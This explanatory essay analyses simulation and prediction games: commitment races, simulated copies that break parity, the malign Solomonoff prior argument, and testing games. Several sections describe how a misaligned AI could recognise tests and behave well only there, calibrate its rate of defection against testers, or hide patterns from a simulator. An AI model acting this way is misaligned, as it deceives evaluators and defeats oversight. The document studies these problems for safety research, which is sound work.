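If each player can adopt a policy before learning the other's, both have a reason to commit quickly. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this can end badly for everyone. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten others if it thinks they will give in, and will give in to a credible threat. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does.

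An agent commits "first" here if it commits before learning of the other's commitment, regardless of clock time. Each agent learns about the other at its own pace. In the number game, the human settles on 9 knowing only that the program is a good predictor, and the program chooses after seeing the 9.

Two agents can also commit without knowing what the other has committed to. If both write 9, both get nothing. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies severely, but use different formulas for a fair bargain. Each regards the other's reasonable request as bullying, and when they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war. Both would have done better to learn more before committing, but each had a reason to commit early. Kokotajlo says he isn't certain that this is a big problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research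 Agenda* (2026), also warns that AI systems might lock in incompatible demands. It adds that they could use the same ability to promise to cooperate if the other side makes the same promise.

The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) replies that an agent doesn't need to rush. It can think for as long as it likes, provided it doesn't simulate the other side before making its own commitment. Each side then chooses without knowing the other's choice, and each has a reason to keep its demand compatible with what the other is likely to want.

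To keep small mistakes from becoming disasters, the post proposes limited punishments. Suppose two players share a pie and each has committed to taking 51%. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If both end up with x%:

x = 49 − 0.5(51 − x), so x = 47

Because their claims overlap by two points, the two players together lose six points of the pie. Larger overlaps lead to much larger losses. If each had claimed 60% under the same kind of rule, each would have been left with 20%.

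Within days, the post's author reported a possibly fatal flaw. A player could add an exception to its commitment and give in to any opponent that locked in a demand without knowing about the exception. This avoids pointless fights with stubborn opponents and doesn't seem to encourage stubbornness, since the exception excludes opponents who commit in order to exploit it. But if many players add the exception, those who commit early without knowing about it win after all. The author also became less sure that an agent can think about what to commit to without accidentally imagining the other side accurately.

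Accepting unfair demands only some of the time removes the reward for making a demand first, because the chance of acceptance depends on the demand's size and not its timing. This policy can't help two players who both committed to demanding 9 before learning about each other, and it has to influence opponents before they commit. One commenter on the 2025 post argues that it can, because refusing a stubborn opponent punishes the earlier decision to become stubborn. This works only if whoever made that decision foresaw the refusal. The post's author thinks even a mind too simple to run a simulation might foresee it, if the other side's decision rule is simple enough to imagine.

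## The case that a simulated agent can win by acting differently in simulation

A player that gains from being predicted wants its copy to behave exactly as it does, but a player in a game of pure conflict wants its copy to behave differently, because its opponent will use every accurate prediction against it. This leads to a third view of who gains from simulation, that an agent can beat an opponent who relies on simulating it if the agent can break parity, meaning that its copies act differently from the real agent.

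How much the agent gains depends on whether it can recognise a simulation, whether it has private randomness, and whether its copies can differ from each other. If they can differ, running many copies may mislead the simulator about the agent's full range of behaviour.

### Escaping in the ten-path game

The simulator wins the ten-path game by picking the same path as the agent. If it runs an exact copy of the agent, the agent's chance of winning falls from nine in ten to zero.

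Suppose the agent always recognises a simulation, and the simulator doesn't suspect this. The agent decides in advance to take path 10 in a simulation and path 1 in reality. The simulator runs the copy, sees it take path 10, takes path 10 too, and loses. The agent wins every time, so it does better than it would if simulation were impossible.

The agent needs this rule before the simulation starts, because the copy and the real agent can't confer. The copy also has to hide what it has noticed. If it paused for an unusually long time before choosing, the simulator might stop trusting it.

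An agent that can't recognise a simulation can instead choose by rolling a die that the simulator can't predict. This restores the agent's nine-in-ten chance of winning, because the copy's roll is independent of its own. Even if the simulator knows exactly how the agent chooses and runs a thousand copies, the simulator's chance of winning is still one in ten.

Private randomness gives the same protection in every zero-sum game with a finite number of actions. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that each player in such a game has a mixed strategy that guarantees the player's equilibrium payoff on average, even if the opponent knows the probabilities and responds to them as well as possible. Simulation hurts the simulated player in these games only if it reveals more than the probabilities.

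The agent does have to choose the right probabilities, and equal ones aren't always right. Suppose there are two paths. The agent wins 1 if it avoids the simulator, but loses 3 if the simulator catches it on path 1 and 1 if the simulator catches it on path 2. If the agent takes path 1 with probability p, its average payoff is:

against a simulator on path 1: −3p + (1 − p) = 1 − 4p

against a simulator on path 2: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

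If the agent tosses a fair coin, a simulator who knows this will wait on path 1, and the agent will lose 1 on average. When p is one third, the two payoffs are equal, and the agent loses only a third of a point on average, even if the simulator knows p. Without private randomness, the agent's best option against an exact simulation would be to take path 2 and lose 1.

### When the simulator can block nine paths

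A second game is much harder for the agent, because the simulator blocks nine of the ten paths and the agent wins only if it takes the one left open. Without simulation, the agent has a one in ten chance of winning. If the simulator runs an exact copy of the agent first, the agent cannot win, because the simulator blocks the path that the copy took.

Suppose the copy takes path 1 and the real agent always takes some other path. A simulator who trusts the copy blocks path 1, then has eight blocks left for the other nine paths. If it places them at random, the agent's path is open with probability 1/9. This is slightly better than the 1/10 chance the agent would have had without the simulation, because the simulator wasted a block on path 1.

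The agent does better still if the simulator runs many copies and blocks every path that any of them takes. Each copy can pick at random from paths 1 to 9, while the real agent takes path 10. If the copies have taken m different paths between them, the simulator blocks those m and has 9 − m blocks left for the other 10 − m paths. It leaves one of them open, so path 10 is open with probability 1/(10 − m):

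| Different paths taken by the copies | Agent's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/9 |
| 5 | 1/5 |
| 8 | 1/2 |
| 9 | 1 |

All nine paths appear after about 25 runs on average. The simulator then blocks all nine and leaves path 10 open.

This would fool only a very naive simulator. If the agent really chose among all ten paths at random, the chance that it would never take path 10 in 100 runs would be about 1 in 38,000. A simulator who noticed that path 10 was missing would block it first.

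The agent could make the pattern less obvious by having its copies use only a few paths, as if it had favourites. If the copies take only paths 1 to 4 and the real agent picks at random from the other six, a trusting simulator will block the first four and five of the remaining six, so the agent wins one time in six. This resembles steganography, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking data, because the copies' choices must serve the agent's purpose while looking like those of an agent that hasn't noticed the simulation. The argument's boldest claim is that an agent with these abilities has at worst a 1/9 chance of winning and at best a certain win.

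### When the simulator stops trusting the copy

The claimed minimum of 1/9 is wrong. A simulator can ignore the copies and choose at random which path to leave open. The agent then wins one time in ten, whichever path it takes.

A simulator who knows the agent's trick can do even better. If the real agent never takes the same path as its copy, the simulator can run the copy, leave open the path the copy takes, and win every time. An agent that breaks parity predictably is therefore as badly off as it would be under an exact simulation.

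The same problem affects the ten-path game. If the simulator knows that the agent takes path 10 in simulations and path 1 in reality, the simulator takes path 1 and always wins. If it knows only that the real path differs from the copy's, it can rule out one path and guess among the other nine. This raises its chance of winning from 1/10 to 1/9, so the agent would have done slightly better by choosing a path at random.

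The agent could anticipate this too. If the simulator is going to leave open the path that the copy took, the real agent should take it, and then the simulator should block it again. This reasoning can go on forever unless the copy's choice gives the simulator no useful information, in which case the agent wins the second game one time in ten.

If a simulated copy's choice needn't match the real agent's, the copy's choice is like a message saying "I will take path 10". Game theorists call such a message cheap talk, because sending it doesn't itself change anyone's payoff or commit the sender to anything. In a zero-sum game between players who know each other's strategies, cheap talk benefits neither player. Each can ignore the message and play its original equilibrium strategy, which guarantees it at least the payoff it would have expected without the message. Since one player's gain is the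 other's loss, neither can get more than that.

Lying does work in practice, though, and the economist Vincent Crawford tried to explain why. In Crawford's (2001) model of a zero-sum game, one player sends the other a message about its intended action that doesn't itself affect payoffs, and then both choose simultaneously. He pointed out that standard game theory has trouble explaining lies to opponents because it assumes that players' expectations about each other are correct. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford 2003) therefore allowed for players who reason imperfectly. His starting example was the Allies' feint at Calais before the D-Day landings in Normandy. In some of the main cases he studied, rational players exploit less rational ones without being fooled themselves.

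Applied to simulation, this means that an agent can profit from misleading copies if enough simulators trust them. Suppose some simulators believe whatever the copy shows, while the rest know the agent's strategy and respond as well as they can. The agent can't tell which kind it faces. The path games then give these results:

| Game and deception | Agent's chance against a trusting simulator | Agent's chance against a knowing simulator | Share of trusting simulators needed to beat a private die roll |
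|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-path game: the real agent picks at random from the nine paths its copy didn't take | 1 | 8/9 | Over 10% |
| Nine paths blocked, one copy: the real agent does the same | 1/9 | 0 | Over 90% |
| Nine paths blocked, many copies: the copies cover paths 1 to 9 and the real agent takes path 10 | 1 | 0 | Over 10% |

In the first case, if a share t of simulators are trusting, the agent wins with probability t + (1 − t) × 8/9, which is more than 9/10 when t is more than 1/10. A simulator who sees through the deception gains little, because the real agent still chooses at random among nine paths. In the second case, a trusting simulator raises the agent's chance only from 1/10 to 1/9, while a knowing one reduces it to zero.

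### When copies only sometimes recognise a simulation

So far, the copy has either always recognised a simulation or never done so. The following calculation, which is original and not taken from the literature, covers the cases in between for the ten-path game. It makes three assumptions:

- The copy recognises the simulation with probability d and gives no sign of having done so.
- The real agent never mistakes reality for a simulation.
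- The copy and the real agent share the same random seed, so they take the same path unless the copy recognises the simulation.

The simulator runs one copy, and both players know d and each other's strategies. Leaving aside the cost of simulating:

simulator's chance of winning = max(1 − d, 1/10)

The simulator can do at least this well, because it can choose the better of two strategies. If it takes the same path as the copy, it wins whenever the copy has failed to recognise the simulation, which happens with probability 1 − d. If it ignores the copy and guesses at random, it wins with probability 1/10.

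The agent can also stop it from doing any better. Let the shared seed select the real path at random, with each path equally likely. A copy that doesn't recognise the simulation takes this path. A copy that does recognise it knows which path the real agent will take, because it has the same seed, and picks at random from the other nine. When the simulator sees the copy take some path, the probabilities are:

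the real agent takes the same path: 1 − d

the real agent takes any particular other path: d/9

If d is at most 0.9, the first probability is at least as large as the second, so the simulator's best strategy is to follow the copy, which wins with probability 1 − d.

Above 0.9, the agent has to adjust its plan. If the copy always avoided the real path after recognising the simulation, the simulator would do better to pick one of the other paths, with a chance of d/9. The copy should therefore sometimes take the real path on purpose, with probability r, chosen so that the copy's path is no more or less likely than any other to be the real one:

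(1 − d) + d × r = 1/10, so r = (d − 0.9)/d

All ten paths are then equally likely, and the simulator wins one time in ten.

| Probability that the copy recognises the simulation (d) | Simulator's chance of winning | Simulator's payoff | Value of the copy to the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 10% | −0.8 | 0 |

The last column compares the simulator's payoff with the −0.8 it gets by guessing. When d is 0.5, the simulator should still follow the copy, even though it knows the copy will mislead it half the time. The simulation is then worth at most 0.8 to it.

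Raising d above 0.9 gives the agent no further advantage over a competent simulator. Even an agent that recognises every simulation wins only nine times in ten, the same as it would with a private die roll and no ability to recognise simulations. It can win more often only if the simulator trusts the copy when it shouldn't.

The formula also depends on the simulator running only one copy. Suppose it can run the agent repeatedly with the same seed, and each copy has an independent chance of recognising the simulation. If d is 0.3, about 70% of the copies will take the real path, so the simulator can identify it as the most common choice. If d is 0.5, the agent can protect itself by using the shared seed to choose the same decoy path in every copy that recognises the simulation. The real path and the decoy then appear equally often, and the simulator can only guess between them.

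An agent can get the same protection by recognising reality instead. If the copy never knows what it is, but the real agent recognises reality with probability d and then switches to another path, the two paths still match with probability 1 − d. In a 2025 paper on AI testing, Kovařík and colleagues discuss a related model in which an AI occasionally sees conclusive evidence that it is in a test or in real use. If it has a good chance of seeing such evidence in real use, its best plan may be to behave well until that happens, which means it passes every test, however many the testers run.

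### The Volkswagen emissions software

Kovařík and colleagues give the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of breaking parity outside game theory. Diesel cars carried software that could detect an emissions test and temporarily switch to a low-emission mode. The same software controlled the car in the test and on the road, but it received different inputs and behaved differently.

The car in the test corresponds to the simulated copy, and the testers correspond to a trusting simulator. Like an agent that takes path 10 in simulations and path 1 in reality, the software needed only a sign that a test was under way and a rule for what to do then, so it didn't have to be intelligent.

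If the testers had known the rule, they would have learned very little from a clean result about the car's emissions on the road, though they would still have learned that the car could run cleanly. Kovařík and colleagues similarly argue that when an AI system recognises a test, a good result can show that it is able to do something, but a bad result doesn't show that it can't, since it may have failed on purpose.

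Their paper also shows how badly a tester can misjudge such a system. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its AI coding assistant is misaligned, meaning that it wants to write code with security holes. The company assumes that a misaligned assistant would do this 1% of the time, whether or not it was in a test. If the assistant passes 1,000 tests, the company will calculate that the probability of misalignment has fallen below 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant can recognise every test and cares only about what happens afterwards, it will pass all 1,000 as reliably as an aligned one, so the probability should still be 50%.

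The people who wrote the Volkswagen software meant to mislead the testers, but behaviour can also come to differ under test without anyone intending it. The same paper describes an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The researchers wanted to avoid organisms that multiplied quickly, so they checked how fast the organisms multiplied during particular test episodes. The organisms evolved to multiply quickly except in those episodes.

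Testers often respond once they discover the deception. Virus writers design viruses to distinguish real targets from honeypots, decoy machines that antivirus companies set up to study viruses. The companies then build more convincing honeypots, and Kovařík and colleagues describe the result as an arms race. In the formula, virus writers try to increase d, and antivirus companies try to reduce it.

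### When an agent wants its copies to be accurate

A carmaker whose cars really are clean would want buyers and regulators to trust the test. Similarly, an agent that hopes to cooperate with a simulator needs the simulator's copies of it to be accurate.

In the trust game, even a small chance that the AI recognises a simulation can destroy this trust. Alice can pay 7 to simulate Bobble's AI before deciding whether to trust it with her savings. Suppose an AI that plans to defect recognises the simulation with probability d and, when it does, pretends to be cooperative. If Alice always simulates and trusts an AI that appears to cooperate, Bobble gets 25 by cooperating and an average of 150d by defecting. Defecting is better for Bobble whenever d is above 25/150, or one in six.

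Below that level, Alice can still keep Bobble mostly honest, but she has to simulate more often. Let s be the probability that she simulates and q the probability that Bobble defects. Each player has to be indifferent between its options:

Bobble: 25 = 150(1 − s) + 150ds, so s = (5/6)/(1 − d)

Alice: 100q = 7 + 100dq, so q = 7/(100(1 − d))

| Probability that a defecting AI recognises the sandbox | Alice simulates | Bobble defects | Alice's payoff | Bobble's payoff |
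|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 7% | 16.25 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 93% | 7.8% | 15.28 | 25 |
| 0.15 | 98% | 8.2% | 14.71 | 25 |
| Above 1/6 | Never | Would defect if trusted | 0 | 0 |

Once d passes one in six, Alice can't trust the AI even if she simulates it every time, so she walks out. Bobble loses the 25 it could have earned. Bobble would be better off with an AI that couldn't recognise the sandbox, provided it could convince Alice of this.

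Allies who want to coordinate need accuracy even more. Suppose two friends want to meet at one of ten cafés, and one simulates the other to find out where she will go. This is the ten-path game, except that both players now want their choices to match. With an accurate copy, the friends always meet. If the copy and the real friend choose independently at random, the two friends meet one time in ten. If the copy always picks a different café from the real friend, and the friend who runs it trusts it, they never meet.

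An agent also has to predict itself. Before it accepts a job or makes a promise, it may want to run a copy of itself to see whether it would follow through. If its copies mislead everyone who simulates them, they will mislead the agent too, and it may make promises it won't keep.

Sometimes the agent wants a partner to predict one of its choices but not another. In the startup game, pure-strategy simulation ruins the deal because it reveals the second player's password. If the password comes from a private random source, simulation doesn't reveal it, so the first player leaves the account alone and the project can go ahead. In their 2024 paper on unpredictable randomisation, Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that some games in which the simulated player needs privacy have better outcomes under mixed-strategy than pure-strategy simulation.

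An agent that deals with both allies and enemies would ideally mislead only its enemies. One suggestion is to give trusted simulators a way to identify themselves, so that a simulated copy can tell when to act as the real agent would. A simple password stored in the program wouldn't be safe, because an enemy with a copy of the program could find it.

A digital signature could solve this problem. The ally signs each simulation with a secret key, while the agent's program contains only a public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. An enemy who copies the whole program then still can't imitate the ally. Each signature has to apply to one particular simulation, or an enemy could reuse an old signature. The agent also has to keep the secret key for its own simulations where the enemy can't copy it.

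The signature identifies friendly simulations, but it doesn't help the agent tell a hostile simulation from reality, since neither carries a signature. The agent's owner could instead send the real agent a signed message at the moment of the actual game. Any copy that hadn't received the message would know it was in a simulation. An enemy who knew this would have no reason to trust an unsigned copy, so in the ten-path game the enemy would go back to guessing and win one time in ten.

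## Simulated reasoners who try to influence a predictor

In the games so far, the simulator knew whom it was simulating, but a predictor that tests enormous numbers of programs against its data might also simulate people nobody meant to simulate. Some writers argue that these people could work out their situation and distort the predictor's forecasts. Unlike copies that break parity to help the real agent, they would be acting for themselves, and their aims would not be part of any game the predictor's users think they are playing.

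Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in a 2016 blog post, and Xu (2020) filled in the steps in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. "Malign" means that the predictions may serve someone else's purposes.

### Solomonoff induction

The predictor in the argument uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. It considers every possible computer program and gives shorter programs more weight. As *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) sets out, a program p that is ℓ(p) bits long has weight 2^−ℓ(p), and the probability of seeing a string of bits x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

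M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), over all programs p whose output begins with x

probability that the next bit is 1 = M(x followed by 1) / M(x)

After seeing 0101, for example, the predictor drops every program whose output doesn't start with 0101. It then compares the total weight of the remaining programs that output 0 next with the total weight of those that output 1 next. The initial weights are called the Solomonoff prior, or universal prior.

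*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) states that the predictions become accurate given enough data, if a computable process generates that data. But no computer can calculate the weights exactly. The weights also depend on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* (2026) contrasts advocates' hope that the method may solve the philosophical problem of induction with the established view among Bayesians that no prior is truly universal.

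A program that is k bits shorter than its rival starts with 2^k times the weight. If both then predict the same data correctly, the ratio doesn't change. Suppose two programs have each predicted a million bits without a mistake and now disagree about the next one. If no other program matters, their lengths settle the forecast:

| Length of program A compared with program B | Weight of A relative to B | Probability given to A's next bit |
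|---|---|---|
| 10 bits longer | 1/1,024 | 0.1% |
| Equal | 1 | 50% |
| 3 bits shorter | 8 | 89% |
| 10 bits shorter | 1,024 | 99.9% |

A million correct predictions don't help B catch up with A. If A is wrong about the next bit, the predictor drops it, but someone may already have acted on the forecast.

### How the reasoners would gain influence

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a case where this could matter. A person will spend a year thinking in a sealed room and then write down their conclusions. Instead of waiting, other people ask the predictor what the person will write and act on the answer.

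One program that predicts the text simulates our universe and reads off what the person writes. Another simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and reproduce the text. The argument that this second program could end up in control goes as follows:

1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent life evolves in some of them.
2. The inhabitants discover that their physics is simple. They infer that their universe has a good deal of weight in the Solomonoff prior, and that someone may be using part of it as a prediction.
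3. They work out which part a short program would read, who might be relying on it, and what data that predictor will have seen.
4. They make that part of their universe reproduce the data, so the predictor keeps their program.
5. When an important decision depends on the next bits, they output whatever will lead the predictor's users to do what they want.

Such a roundabout program could still be the shorter one. Xu compares it to a version of Python in which programmers must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program is then to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and add a command that runs it.

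For the first step, Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. Xu estimates about 4 bytes for the rules in a favourable language, 8 for a starting pattern that produces intelligent life, and 2 for an instruction about which cell to read and when. Allowing for error, Xu suggests that a universe with reasoners takes between 10 and 1,000 bytes to describe. The figure for the starting pattern is a guess, and Xu doesn't claim to be an expert.

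The reasoners can also concentrate on the predictors worth influencing. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours the reasoners' own universe, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring all the other cases, the reasoners can give the rest between a billion and a trillion times as much attention, a gain of 30 to 40 bits. The part of this gain that comes from guessing the version of the prior is called the "anthropic update".

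Xu argues that a program can predict honestly and then cheat without containing an instruction to start cheating. The program contains the physics, the starting pattern and the reading rule, and the people who evolve inside it come up with the plan themselves. Xu is replying to the objection that such a program must be longer than one that stays honest, because it needs the extra instruction.

### How they choose a direction

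In the discussion of Xu's post, one reader asked how the reasoners could know which way to bias their output. Many predictors may be running the same simple universe, and an output that helps with one may be useless or harmful with another. The reader thought this made the reasoners look "blindly mischievous" rather than malign. The reply was that they can pick one predictor at random and act as if it were the only one, because a hundredth of the possible gains is better than nothing.

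The reasoners lose surprisingly little influence when their choices are spread across many targets. Suppose they could target any of 100 predictors, and their universe would have 1,000 times the weight of the honest explanation in any one predictor if they always chose that one. Programs that differ only in a few random bits can produce near-identical universes whose inhabitants choose different targets, so about 1% of the weight goes to each target. The reasoners who chose a given predictor still outweigh the honest explanation by 10 to 1 and control 91% of its forecast. The predictor drops the universes whose inhabitants chose a different target as soon as their output fails to match its data.

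Once the reasoners have chosen a target, they decide how to influence the prediction by studying the predictor's world and working out what each possible output would lead its users to do. If the users are asking which program to write next, for example, the reasoners could recommend one that serves their own aims.

Reasoners in different universes may want opposite things, so their efforts might cancel out. Xu answers that a program's weight falls so steeply with its length that the simplest universe may dominate, and that few universes will care about the same decision. If 100 equally simple ones did care, each could act 1% of the time and take a hundredth of the resources on average. They might also make a deal, though they couldn't communicate and would have to work out its terms by predicting each other. These replies explain why the influence needn't cancel, but they don't establish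 that any of it would outweigh an honest program.

### The cost of finding the right predictor

Whether the reasoners can influence the predictor depends on how many bits each side needs. One critic of Christiano's argument points out that the reasoners can't observe what their program outputs. They can't tell which part of their universe it reads, and for every program that writes a 1 at some point, an equally short one writes a 0.

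Christiano replied that honest programs face the same difficulty. To predict what a particular camera on Earth will record, a program has to simulate the universe, find the camera in it, and translate the camera's signals into bits. The reasoners can use whichever places in their universe are easiest to specify, and they can use many at once. If guessing between 0 and 1 halves the weight of both explanations, the ratio between their weights stays the same.

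The critic's stronger point was that a program could look directly for data that someone is using to make an important decision. It would have the same advantage in choosing targets as the simulated reasoners, but would not contain any reasoners trying to deceive the predictor. The critic guessed that this program would need about 30 bits. The critic estimated about 96 bits for a universe where reasoners evolve before the output begins, correctly guess how to control it, decide to imitate a predictor's data, and then deceive the predictor. On those figures, the direct program has about 70 billion billion (2^66) times the weight. The critic later took 15 bits off the larger estimate, which still left the reasoners with almost no influence.

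Christiano expected the opposite result. He argued that an advanced civilisation could build something easier to find than whatever the honest program can search for. Neither side could calculate the programs' true lengths. Because each bit of length doubles or halves a program's weight, a modest error in their guesses could turn near-total control into almost none.

### Whether good predictions rule out manipulation

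*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes that when Solomonoff induction predicts a fixed sequence that some program can generate, the number of wrong predictions is at most proportional to the length of the shortest such program. So the reasoners can't deceive the predictor indefinitely. But the limit doesn't restrict when the mistakes occur, so one can still fall on an important prediction.

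The limit also assumes that a computable process generates the data. If people act on the predictor's forecasts, the data may depend on those forecasts, which come from Solomonoff induction and so aren't computable. The limit is then no longer guaranteed.

### Whether the predictor can reason back

The people using the predictor can also think about the reasoners. Xu suggests that they could choose the programming language based on precise details of their own history. The reasoners would then have to reproduce that history to know how much weight their universe had. If everyone refused to use the Solomonoff prior for important decisions, the reasoners would gain nothing by influencing it, but this fails if anyone does use it for such decisions.

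A predictor that reasons in a more human way may be vulnerable too. Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, imagines an AI oracle that always honestly gives its best prediction. Humanity asks it whether their president will be satisfied in ten years if they fight a hostile alien civilisation, and if they give in to the aliens' demands instead. All the ordinary evidence favours fighting. But the oracle reasons that for every real decision like this, other civilisations may have run millions of simulations in which an oracle is asked the same questions. It thinks most of those civilisations have values closer to the aliens' than to ours, so they would show a simulated oracle a satisfied president only if humanity gave in. It concludes that it is probably in such a simulation and predicts that giving in will turn out better.

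Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was to ask for a probability without considering the stakes. A real decision could affect much of the universe, while a decision in a short simulation affects very little. Suppose the oracle is 99.9% sure that it is simulated, but the decision matters a million times more if it isn't. The real case then counts for 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, and the simulated case for 0.999 × 1, or about 1. Someone who cares about the consequences should therefore act almost entirely on the real case, and the simulators gain nothing by running more simulations. This defence fails if they can make the simulated stakes large enough.

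Others expect a capable AI to see through the scheme without such a rule. One commenter on nostalgebraist (2024), *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, thinks that an AI built from today's language models could discount universes full of manipulators, just as people can. A review posted below Xu's article, however, argues that the problem affects any powerful agent that prefers simple explanations and frames its theories in terms of its own observations. Such an agent needs to explain why it sees the world from one particular viewpoint, and "someone is simulating this viewpoint" may explain that more simply than ordinary physics does.

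### Whether the reasoners could predict the predictor

The most doubtful step is the third, in which the reasoners work out who is using their output and what data that predictor will see. nostalgebraist points out that the reasoners live inside a computer program, so they can only run what a program can compute. Since Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, they can't simulate a world where someone uses it.

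The simulated reasoners could simulate someone using a practical approximation of the ideal predictor, but they probably couldn't influence that person's predictions. Anyone who builds a predictor for real use wants answers quickly and will favour fast programs, and a program that has to simulate billions of years of evolution before it produces a useful bit is extremely slow. The ideal predictor ignores running time, so the reasoners can influence it, but they can't simulate it.

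Timing is also a problem. If the reasoners simulate a predictor that is running their own universe, their simulation contains a copy of themselves running the same simulation, and so on. Each layer runs more slowly than the one above it, so the moment when the predictor reads their output may be far in their own past by the time their simulation reaches it. They would have to foresee what the predictor needs without fully simulating it.

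In reply, one commenter compares the reasoners to an expert who is one of ten advising a government. The expert can guess what makes the government trust an adviser and exploit this without building a copy of the government. Chess programs can also plan against opponents who are planning against them. Some play well even if they assume that moves far in the future will be random.

nostalgebraist doubts that the analogy carries over. Each simulated predictor would have to be a cruder approximation than the one containing it, and nobody has shown that the errors stay small from layer to layer. Another commenter suggests that if a universe can respond to predictions of its own behaviour, the only message it can reliably send may be random noise, much as the only stable way to play rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random. Others in the discussion disagree, and nobody there offers a formal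 model that would settle it.

Giving the predictor a speed prior, which penalises slow programs, might remove most of the simulated civilisations, but Xu notes that this may not be enough. The AI researcher Evan Hubinger has argued that a fast program might find and run another program that gives less weight to speed, and that second program could then pursue its own aims.

The LessWrong forum's *Malign Prior Arguments* page lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025. The latest, *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025), is by a former sceptic who now partly accepts the argument. Wyeth observes that Solomonoff induction doesn't account for the possibility that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts. Any real predictor is part of its world, so Wyeth thinks an attacker might be able to exploit this mistake, though he still has many reservations. One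 commenter expects the attack to fail once somebody tries to work it out formally, and adds that any robot we could build would have to use an approximation, to which the argument may or may not apply.

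## The case that an agent unsure whether it is being tested will behave

The reasoners in the previous argument have to work out who is using their output. An AI system under test may not even be able to tell whether its next action is real. In that case, it can't misbehave only when its actions are real, because any plan it adopts also applies in the test. Misbehaving risks failing the test and losing the chance to act for real, so even an agent with bad intentions has a reason to behave well much of the time.

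### The testing game

In their 2025 paper on AI testing, Kovařík and colleagues model this as a game between a tester and an AI that may be misaligned, meaning it wants something the tester doesn't. The tester simulates the AI by running a copy of it on a task. If the copy defects by doing what the tester doesn't want, the tester rejects the AI and both get a payoff of 0. If the copy complies, the tester deploys the AI, and a second copy does the same kind of task for real.

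Payoffs depend only on the real task, where a misaligned AI gets 1 for defecting and a smaller amount, u, for complying. The tester gets 1 if the deployed AI complies and −1 if it defects.

The deployed copy doesn't remember the test, and the test looks exactly like the real task. This is a case of imperfect recall. The AI knows the rules of the game, but when it acts, it can't tell whether it is being tested or has been deployed. It therefore has to defect with the same probability in both stages.

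Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, describe two ways such a test can help. Screening means catching a misaligned AI before deployment. Discipline means a misaligned AI that gets through still behaves well at least some of the time.

### The best rate of misbehaviour

Suppose the tester runs N tests and deploys the AI only if it complies in all of them. If the AI defects with probability p each time, it passes with probability (1 − p)^N, and each real task is then worth p + (1 − p)u to it on average. It chooses p to maximise the product:

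(1 − p)^N × (p + (1 − p)u)

The algebra is easier with g = 1 − p, the probability of complying. The product becomes g^N − (1 − u)g^(N+1), and at its highest point the slope is zero:

N × g^(N−1) − (N + 1)(1 − u) × g^N = 0

g = N / ((N + 1)(1 − u))

p = 1 − N / ((N + 1)(1 − u)), or 0 if that is negative

If there is one test and u = 0, the AI is indifferent between complying in a real task and never being deployed, and the formula gives p = 1/2. The AI passes the test half the time and, when it passes, defects in the real task half the time, for an average payoff of 1/4. It would gain nothing by always defecting, because it would never pass the test, or by always complying, because complying in the real task is worth nothing to it.

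With 1,000 tests, p, the chance that a misaligned AI misbehaves on a given task, falls to 1/1,001. The AI then passes every test about 37% of the time. Kovařík and colleagues apply this to their coding assistant, which will write 10,000 programs once deployed. If it is misaligned and passes every test, it puts security holes in about 10 of them.

| Number of tests | AI defects | AI passes every test | Defections in 10,000 real tasks, if deployed |
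|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% of the time | 50% | 5,000 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 39% | 909 |
| 100 | 1% | 37% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 37% | 10 |

Adding tests makes the AI behave better but does little to expose it. The chance of catching it stays below about 63% no matter how many tests there are, because the AI defects less often when there are more of them.

In the earlier examples, a misaligned assistant either defected at a fixed rate or recognised every test. The company again starts with a 50% estimate that the assistant is misaligned:

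| What a misaligned assistant does | It passes 1,000 tests | Chance that an assistant that passed is misaligned | Its defections in 10,000 real tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects in 1% of tasks, whatever the tests | 0.004% | Under 1 in 20,000 | 100 |
| Chooses its best rate but can't recognise tests | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

A company that wrongly assumed a misaligned assistant would misbehave at a fixed rate of 1% would be far too confident after a clean result. But if the assistant can't recognise tests and chooses the rate that is best for it, an assistant that passes them while misaligned does only a tenth of the damage the company had feared.

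### What the AI gains by complying

The results depend heavily on u, which measures how the AI feels about being deployed and then doing what the tester wants. With 10 tests and the same 50% starting estimate, the formula gives:

| Value of complying to the AI (u) | AI defects | AI passes all 10 tests | Chance that an AI that passed is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 55% of the time | 0.04% | 0.04% |
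| −0.1 | 17% | 15% | 13% |
| 0 | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| 0.05 | 4% | 64% | 39% |
| 0.1 | Never | 100% | 50% |

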